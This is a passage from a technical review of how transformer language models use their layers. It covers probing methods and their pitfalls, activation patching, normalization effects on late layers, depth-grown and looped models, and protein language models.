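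Differences in activation size also distort comparisons across layers. Activations in the late layers of OLMo 2 1B are about eight times as large as in the early ones. At the last checkpoint, the late layers appeared to tolerate seven times as much noise, which would have looked like strong evidence that they refine the representation. After rescaling, the ratio was about two. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the remaining difference is real, because layers also differ in the shape of their activation clouds.

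A fine-tuning experiment provides better evidence that models can differ even when probes on them are equally accurate. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of an early checkpoint on fairy tales and fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin. Probe accuracy at the best layer was 74–75% in all three cases. After correction for scale, the copy trained on repeated statements tolerated less noise, 1.37 compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The effect is small, and the confidence interval for the difference between this copy and the fables copy only just excludes zero.

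### Probe error and model size

A score that can't exceed 1 can also make steady progress look like a plateau. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks, such as telling true statements from false ones. They measured the error as 1 − AUROC. For the true-or-false task in Qwen 2.5, the lowest error followed

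error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size reduces the error by about 14%. For a model with an error of 0.18, that adds 2.5 points of AUROC, and for one with an error of 0.06 it adds only 0.8. The AUROC curve flattens, but the proportional improvement is the same from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The other families followed the same kind of law with different slopes, from a 7% reduction per doubling in Ministral 3 to 24% in Qwen3.5.

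Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. With D labels, a probe's error above its floor is roughly proportional to D₀/(D + D₀), where D₀ is the number of labels needed to get halfway from chance to the floor. D₀ was about 8,200 for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B model. Comparing model sizes with a few hundred labels therefore measures both how quickly a probe learns and how accurate it can become. This may be one reason Manek's scores don't improve with size, although the properties and the probes also differ.

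Wu and Wei's laws don't show what the extra layers contribute, because their main probe reads all the layers at once and width grows along with depth. Lower error also could come from either refinement or a change of geometry.

### Control tasks and description length

A flexible probe can score well by learning the task from its training labels. Reblitz-Richardson cites two established responses to this problem. One is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers assign each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't represent these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, so its result is less convincing than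 that of a probe that scores 92% and 60%, which has a selectivity of 32 points.

The other response, from Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, measures description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. One version works in blocks:

1. Send the first block of labels without a probe, at one bit each if there are two classes.
2. Train a probe on all the labels sent so far.
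3. Use its probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Repeat until all the labels have been sent, and add up the bits.

Suppose a probe is given 1,000 labels, and at layer 30 it gives the right label a probability of 0.95 once it has seen 100 examples. The description length is 100 + 900 × 0.074 = 167 bits. At layer 10, the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.7 between the 100th and 500th examples, and 0.95 only after that. The description length is then 100 + 400 × 0.515 + 500 × 0.074 = 343 bits. The final accuracy could be the same at both layers, but the property is much easier to read at layer 30. Wu and Wei's finding that larger models need fewer labels suggests that description lengths are shorter in larger models, though Wu and Wei did not compute them.

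Neither method removes cues in the wording. In Reblitz-Richardson's moral sentences, a classifier that only counted words scored 86%, so most of the probe's 95% could come from vocabulary. A second set of sentences was harder to classify by counting words. In one pair, someone gives the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. Trained on three types of such sentences and tested on a fourth, the probe scored 85%, compared with 60% for the word-count classifier. This is good evidence that the layers combine words into something more general, but not that the model uses the result.

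### Activation patching

To test use, researchers can copy activations from one run of the model into another, a method called activation patching. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, applied it to words with two meanings, such as "bank". They ran the model on a sentence for each meaning, copied the vector at the ambiguous word from one run into the other after a given layer, and let the remaining layers finish. The figures show what share of the ten likeliest next tokens then matched those of the source sentence:

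| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

A patch after the last layer, at the position where the model makes its prediction, replaces the prediction itself and must give 100%. Scott and colleagues take the high late figures as evidence that late representations determine the output, but this is true by construction. The rise from the early to the middle layers is more informative because it shows that the vector already contains most of the information that determines the next token many layers before the output. As in the Pythia 12B trace, replacing the whole vector doesn't identify which layer added the decisive part. Replacing a single layer's contribution would come closer to identifying it.

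Readability and geometry also diverged in their measurements. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the median cosine distance between a word's two uses rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late ones. The difference between the next-token predictions, read with the logit lens, kept growing to the end. The late layers brought the two vectors closer together while making the predictions more different, and this change in geometry would not have shown up as a loss of information.

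### Removing the information

Patching shows what a vector is sufficient for. To test whether the model depends on a piece of information, researchers remove the direction that the probe found, as Jalal-Kamali did. *Refit the Probe* shows that the result can mislead even when the probe is very accurate. On one task, between layers 19 and 23, the damage from removing the direction fell from 46 points to less than 1, while the probe's accuracy rose to 99%.

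The effect may be small because these are the model's last layers, where little computation remained that could use the property. Or the stream may also have held the property in other directions, which the removal left intact. Training a new probe after the removal can partly distinguish these explanations. If the new probe still succeeds, the information remained, and the small effect doesn't show that the model can do without it. Self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a deletion, can also reduce the effect.

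A large effect is also ambiguous, because the removed direction may carry other things the model needs. Removing the same number of random directions is a useful but lenient comparison, because a random direction usually carries less of the stream's variance than one a probe has selected.

A probe can read information from a model that has little apparent influence on the model's behavior. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe score of the 11 models Manek tested, but when asked directly to classify the prompts, it performed at chance on the 60% of its answers that Manek could interpret. Reblitz-Richardson also found that interventions on a larger OLMo model had the most effect at layer 0, while probe accuracy peaked at layer 10. Reblitz-Richardson describes this result as exploratory because the experiment had no control for specificity and the peak was unstable.

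No single test establishes where a model computes a property. A reasonable case that it happens at a particular layer would show that probes fail at every position before that layer and succeed at some position after it, that skipping the layer removes the property, and that restoring only that layer's contribution brings it back. Jalal-Kamali, Manek and Reblitz-Richardson did not run this combination of tests.

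### What a plateau supports

Suppose a probe's accuracy rises until layer 36 of 80 and then stays level.

| Conclusion | Does the plateau support it? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the property from layer 36 on | Yes, at the position probed, if the score holds on new examples | Control tasks and word-count baselines |
| The property is absent before layer 36 | No; it may be at another token or in a nonlinear form | Probes at all positions, and nonlinear probes with controls |
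| The model computes the property at layer 36 | No; attention may have delivered it there | Skipping or patching single layers' contributions |
| The layer with the highest score is special | Only if its lead exceeds the noise | Repeated splits, with the layer chosen on separate examples |
| The representation stops changing | No; the geometry can still change, as it does for emotions in Gemma 2 27B until layer 23 | Similarity tables, description length, noise scaled to each layer |
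| The model uses the property | No | Steering, patching and removal, with random directions for comparison |
| The model's prediction has settled | No; the property may be only one input to it | Intermediate predictions, read with a suitable lens |
| The layers after 36 are unnecessary | No | Deleting them and testing more than one kind of task |

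## Models built or trained to use their depth differently

If a model's late layers mostly refine its predictions, the cause could be the task, the architecture or the training. Experiments that change one of these at a time can help separate their effects.

Ordinary transformers can use extra layers for extra steps when a task requires them, so the architecture alone doesn't limit late layers to refinement. A model that gains layers during training relies more on its late layers than one with the same final architecture that had all its layers from the start. A change to the normalization has lowered the loss in several experiments, but the evidence conflicts on whether it makes late layers do more.

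### Tasks that need more layers as inputs grow

Suppose a model receives a map of towns and roads and has to say whether two towns are connected. It can solve this by doubling the length of the routes it checks in each round. The first round finds every pair of towns connected by at most two roads, the second joins those routes to find pairs connected by at most four, and so on. With 128 towns, no shortest route uses more than 127 roads, so seven rounds are enough.

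Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can do this with two layers per round. One layer checks, for every pair of towns and every possible midpoint, whether both halves of the route exist, and the next checks whether any midpoint worked. With the setup and the final readout, n towns require

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. This comes to 32 layers for 128 towns, and doubling the number of towns adds two more. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for maps of every size, even if its width grows as a polynomial in the size of the map.

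The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. It also assumes a simplified form of attention and a blank token for every combination of three towns, which is about 2.1 million for 128 towns. By the same formula, an 80-layer model could handle 2.1 billion towns, but the input would need roughly 10²⁸ blank tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also trained ordinary transformers on a related task. Each token rearranges five objects, and the model has to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. For models with a width of 512 and 6 to 24 layers, they recorded the longest sequence, n tokens, on which accuracy was still at least 95%. The results closely followed

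layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Each doubling of the sequence length therefore takes about five more layers. By this fit, 6 layers can handle about 23 tokens and 24 layers about 310. Width helped much less. In 6-layer models, each doubling of the width added only about seven tokens. If that trend held, a 6-layer model would need a width of more than 500 trillion to match the 24-layer one.

These figures come from the best of several training runs, and the experiment measured accuracy, not what each layer did. But width was a poor substitute for depth, so the extra layers were probably carrying out additional steps.

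Predicting ordinary text may rarely require such long chains of steps. In an early controlled comparison, *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues traded depth for width while keeping the parameter count constant, then tested whether the models could combine familiar elements in new ways. They concluded that deeper models did better, with rapidly diminishing returns. Csordás and colleagues cite this work as finding that depth doesn't help, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

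### How normalization can weaken late layers

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* attributes weak late layers to where the model applies normalization. Most current language models use pre-norm, in which each sublayer takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input. The original transformer used post-norm, which normalizes the stream itself after each sublayer's output is added.

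Under pre-norm, the residual stream vector gets longer with depth, so later layers need larger outputs to have the same effect. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if L earlier layers each added an independent vector of the same length, a layer would have to add one about √L times as long to overwrite what they wrote, or eight times as long after 64 layers.

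A longer stream also makes each layer less responsive to changes in its input. For a sublayer f, the derivative of the new stream with respect to the old one is

I + f′(Norm(x)) · Norm′(x)

The identity matrix I passes a change in the input straight through, and the other term is the sublayer's response to that change. Normalization divides the stream by its size, so if the stream is eight times as large, a given change in it has one-eighth the effect on the sublayer's input. In late layers the response shrinks and the derivative approaches I.

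*ResiDual* (2023) had already found a similar problem. If the layers' contributions are all independent and equally large, the difference between the normalized inputs of neighbouring layers falls as 1/√k, where k is the layer number. Late layers therefore receive nearly the same input as their neighbours.

This would help explain why the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B depend little on one another, though they still adjust the output.

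The growth rate of the stream's variance is less clear. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* describes the growth as exponential, but its proof only places it between linear and exponential. The formula in the proof multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/σ at each layer, where σ is the standard deviation. This adds σ to a variance of σ², so σ increases by about one half per layer, and the variance grows roughly as the square of the depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth. At either slower rate, late layers would still respond less than early ones, but the decline would be more gradual.

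Experiments also suggest that normalization affects how models use their depth. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* compares two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalization. Removing almost any single layer after the first caused little loss of accuracy in the pre-norm model, while the post-norm model depended heavily on its deeper layers. But post-norm models are hard to train, and those in the paper failed to learn at 250 million parameters and above.

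*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers in pre-norm models, from 12 to 32, which isolates the effect of depth in a way that comparisons of released models do not. The layers of the deeper models were less effective and more redundant.

Fahim and Karim give nearly the opposite reason why extra depth can be wasted. They propose that the training signal fades exponentially as it travels down from the output, so the earliest layers of a deep model learn the least. This is hard to reconcile with the layer-removal experiments, in which early layers usually mattered most.

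### Scaling down the inputs of late layers

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* proposes a remedy called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. This halves the input at layer 4 and divides it by eight at layer 64. Smaller inputs generally produce smaller outputs, so the residual stream grows more slowly. In a 130-million-parameter model, the variance at the last layer reached about 25 during training, compared with 175 without scaling.

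The researchers reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-norm | With scaling | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 2.2B | 26.73 | 25.76 | 0.04 |
| 250M | 3.9B | 21.92 | 20.35 | 0.07 |
| 350M | 6.0B | 19.58 | 18.20 | 0.07 |
| 1B | 8.9B | 17.02 | 15.71 | 0.08 |

In a separate series, LayerNorm Scaling reduced the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.69 to 2.50. This is a large gain, but the model trained on only 20 billion tokens, or about three per parameter. A common alternative, which starts certain weights at smaller values, achieved 60% of LayerNorm Scaling's improvement in the 250-million-parameter model, reducing perplexity to 20.98.

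The researchers tested only the 130-million-parameter language model to see whether scaling changed how it used its layers. Removing deep layers hurt the scaled model more than the ordinary one, and the damage was spread more evenly across layers.

Why scaling has this effect is not obvious, because it initially makes late layers' contributions smaller. If each layer's output shrinks by the same factor as its input, and the contributions are independent, a contribution at layer 48 would be about 7% as long as the stream, compared with 15% without scaling. Late layers could become more important only if training then enlarged their contributions.

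The theory doesn't guarantee this either. The paper's bound on how strongly the scaled model responds to changes in its input is a product of the factors

1 + A/(lσ) + B/(l²σ²)

with one factor per layer l and constants A and B. The researchers conclude that the bound keeps growing with depth, which would mean that fewer layers behave like the identity. But if the variance grows linearly, the A term falls as 1/l^1.5 and the B term as 1/l³, so the product levels off.

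In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested LayerNorm Scaling in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 200 and 400 billion tokens. At both sizes, the model with LayerNorm Scaling used its late layers less than the standard one. Its depth score, the average layer weighted by effect on later tokens, was lower, and its predictions settled earlier. Loss fell from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model and rose from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger one. The models, data and length of training all differed from those in the original study, so the reason for the conflicting results is unclear.

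LayerNorm Scaling may also stop helping in very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several methods in models with up to 512 layers. Loss with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256. DeepNet, a method designed for very deep transformers, improved at every depth, and LayerRoPE itself, which widens the residual stream, had the lowest loss throughout. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small model that uses LayerNorm Scaling, suggests that the technique may matter more at greater depth, but these results suggest the opposite for very deep models. The results cover only loss, so they don't show whether any method changed what the layers do.

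### Growing a model during training

Kapl and colleagues were mainly interested in models that gain layers as they train. They used an existing method called MIDAS:

1. Start with a shallow model, typically one with four layers, and train it for a while.
2. Copy the middle block of four layers and insert the copy next to the original.
3. Continue training, so that the two blocks can become different.
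4. Repeat until the model reaches its full depth, which is 24 layers for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Their own variant, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact middle of the model, even if they belong to two different blocks. The finished models have the same architecture as the standard one. These are the results at 1.7 billion parameters:

| Method | Loss | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives | Use of late layers |
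|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% | Baseline |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% | Lower |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% | Higher |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% | Higher |

The reasoning primitives are short synthetic tasks, such as tracking the values assigned to variables. On one of these, the standard model reached its final accuracy by layer 18 under the tuned lens, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores, especially on mathematics, and skipping their late layers hurt performance more.

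This is good evidence that the usual training procedure partly causes weak late layers. The grown models had the same architecture and learned to predict the same kind of text, but they used their depth differently. They also needed less computation to train, since they were shallow for part of the time. The loss was almost identical, so how loss falls with depth may be a poor indicator of how a model uses its layers.

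The reasoning scores are a less reliable guide, because a model can improve at the reasoning tasks without using its late layers more. LayerNorm Scaling raised the score on the primitives by almost ten points while reducing the use of late layers. At 360 million parameters, MIDAS slightly lowered that score, from 30.1% to 28.2%.

Kapl and colleagues also tested the effect of reordering the middle layers of the grown models. Swapping two neighbouring blocks of four layers did relatively little harm. When eight-layer blocks were swapped, the grown models still performed above chance, whereas the standard model fell to chance. Reversing four consecutive layers did much more damage, particularly when they straddled two blocks. The order of layers within a block therefore seems to matter more than the order of the blocks.

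The layers also have roles that recur from block to block. In the middle blocks of the MIDAS model, the third layer of each block draws on the output of almost all earlier layers, and it often changes most when the second layer is skipped. Kapl and colleagues suggest that the model learns a short procedure and repeats it.

Each repetition of a procedure could take a calculation further or make the same result more accurate, as in the ensemble averaging that Liu and colleagues describe. Greater use of late layers is therefore compatible with both hypotheses. Comparing similarity tables before and after each block would help show whether the repeated blocks rearrange concepts.

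### Reusing the same layers

A universal or looped transformer applies the same layers several times, so a later pass can look up anything an early pass can. This might help with two-hop questions that a model fails because it finds the bridge entity too late.

Csordás and colleagues compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a universal transformer that also routes each token through a few of many small expert networks. They trained 244-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic problems, some to predict both the question and the answer and others to predict only the answer. They reasoned that questions are mostly unpredictable, so a model that has to predict them might use layers for that instead of for the calculation.

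All the models did well on problems like those in training. On a harder set, with longer multiplications and divisions, their accuracy was:

| Model | Learns question and answer | Learns answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Csordás and colleagues measured layer use as they had in Llama, by erasing one token's vector at a time. Both the standard transformer and MoEUT used more of their layers when they learned only the answer than when they also learned the question. Even when it also learned the question, MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard transformer, but it scored five points lower.

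Every model trained from scratch, including the standard transformers, used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation, so weight sharing isn't necessary for this behavior. In Llama 3.1 70B, the depth score did not depend on difficulty, so what a model learns to predict seems to matter. But Csordás and colleagues judged layer use by eye on four examples, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

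They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the arithmetic problems for 10,000 steps. By their summary measure, the model now seemed to compute much more deeply. On individual problems, however, the change was mostly limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer, and the other tokens stopped mattering at about the same layer as before. Training on only the answers did not change this. A pretrained model's use of its layers may be hard to change, although longer fine-tuning might have had more effect.

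Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) applied reuse to reasoning in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their recurrent-depth model repeats a block of middle layers a variable number of times, so it can do more computation without more parameters or a longer written answer. Csordás and colleagues argue that the value of such models depends on why ordinary ones use a fixed amount of depth. If the architecture is responsible, recurrence could solve the problem, but if the training objective is responsible, a recurrent model may learn to do the same. A better score with more repetitions would not settle this, because the later repetitions could be refining an answer the model had already found.

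### The same pattern in protein models

Protein language models can show whether weak late layers occur only in models of text. They are transformers that learn to predict amino acids, of which there are about 20, instead of words. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 of these models from seven families. Some are trained to predict the next amino acid, some to fill in masked ones, and some to gradually restore a corrupted sequence, a method called diffusion.

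Researchers skipped layers at some positions in the sequence and measured the effect on later layers at other positions. In most model families, skipping a late layer had little effect, and the difference between late and earlier layers grew with model size. In ESM2, a family of models that fill in masked amino acids, this difference was already visible at 35 million parameters. At 15 billion parameters, much of the second half of the network had little influence on later layers.

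The larger ESM2 models also gained little from their last layers on ProteinGym, a collection of 217 experiments on how mutations affect proteins. Late layers can therefore add little even outside human language and next-token prediction. But all seven families are transformers trained to predict tokens, so comparing them can't show whether the architecture or the training is responsible.

Models that don't work from left to right also had a group of early layers with little effect on other positions. In ESM3, which handles both protein sequences and three-dimensional structures, the early layers were the weakest. Its ProteinGym score hardly changed over the first 60% of the layers, then rose. In those same early layers, the model represented a protein's sequence and structure in similar ways, and the two representations diverged afterwards. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers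 bring the two kinds of input into a common form and that the main computation comes later. If so, the kind of input a model handles can affect which layers do most of the computation, although only one size of ESM3 is publicly available.

ProGen3's late layers were also weak, but unlike in ProGen2, the contrast between early and late layers did not grow with model size. ProGen3 uses a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network. Siji and colleagues think this sparsity may help, in line with *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*. But the cause remains uncertain, because the two ProGen families also differ in training data and range of sizes, and no one trained matched versions with and without experts.
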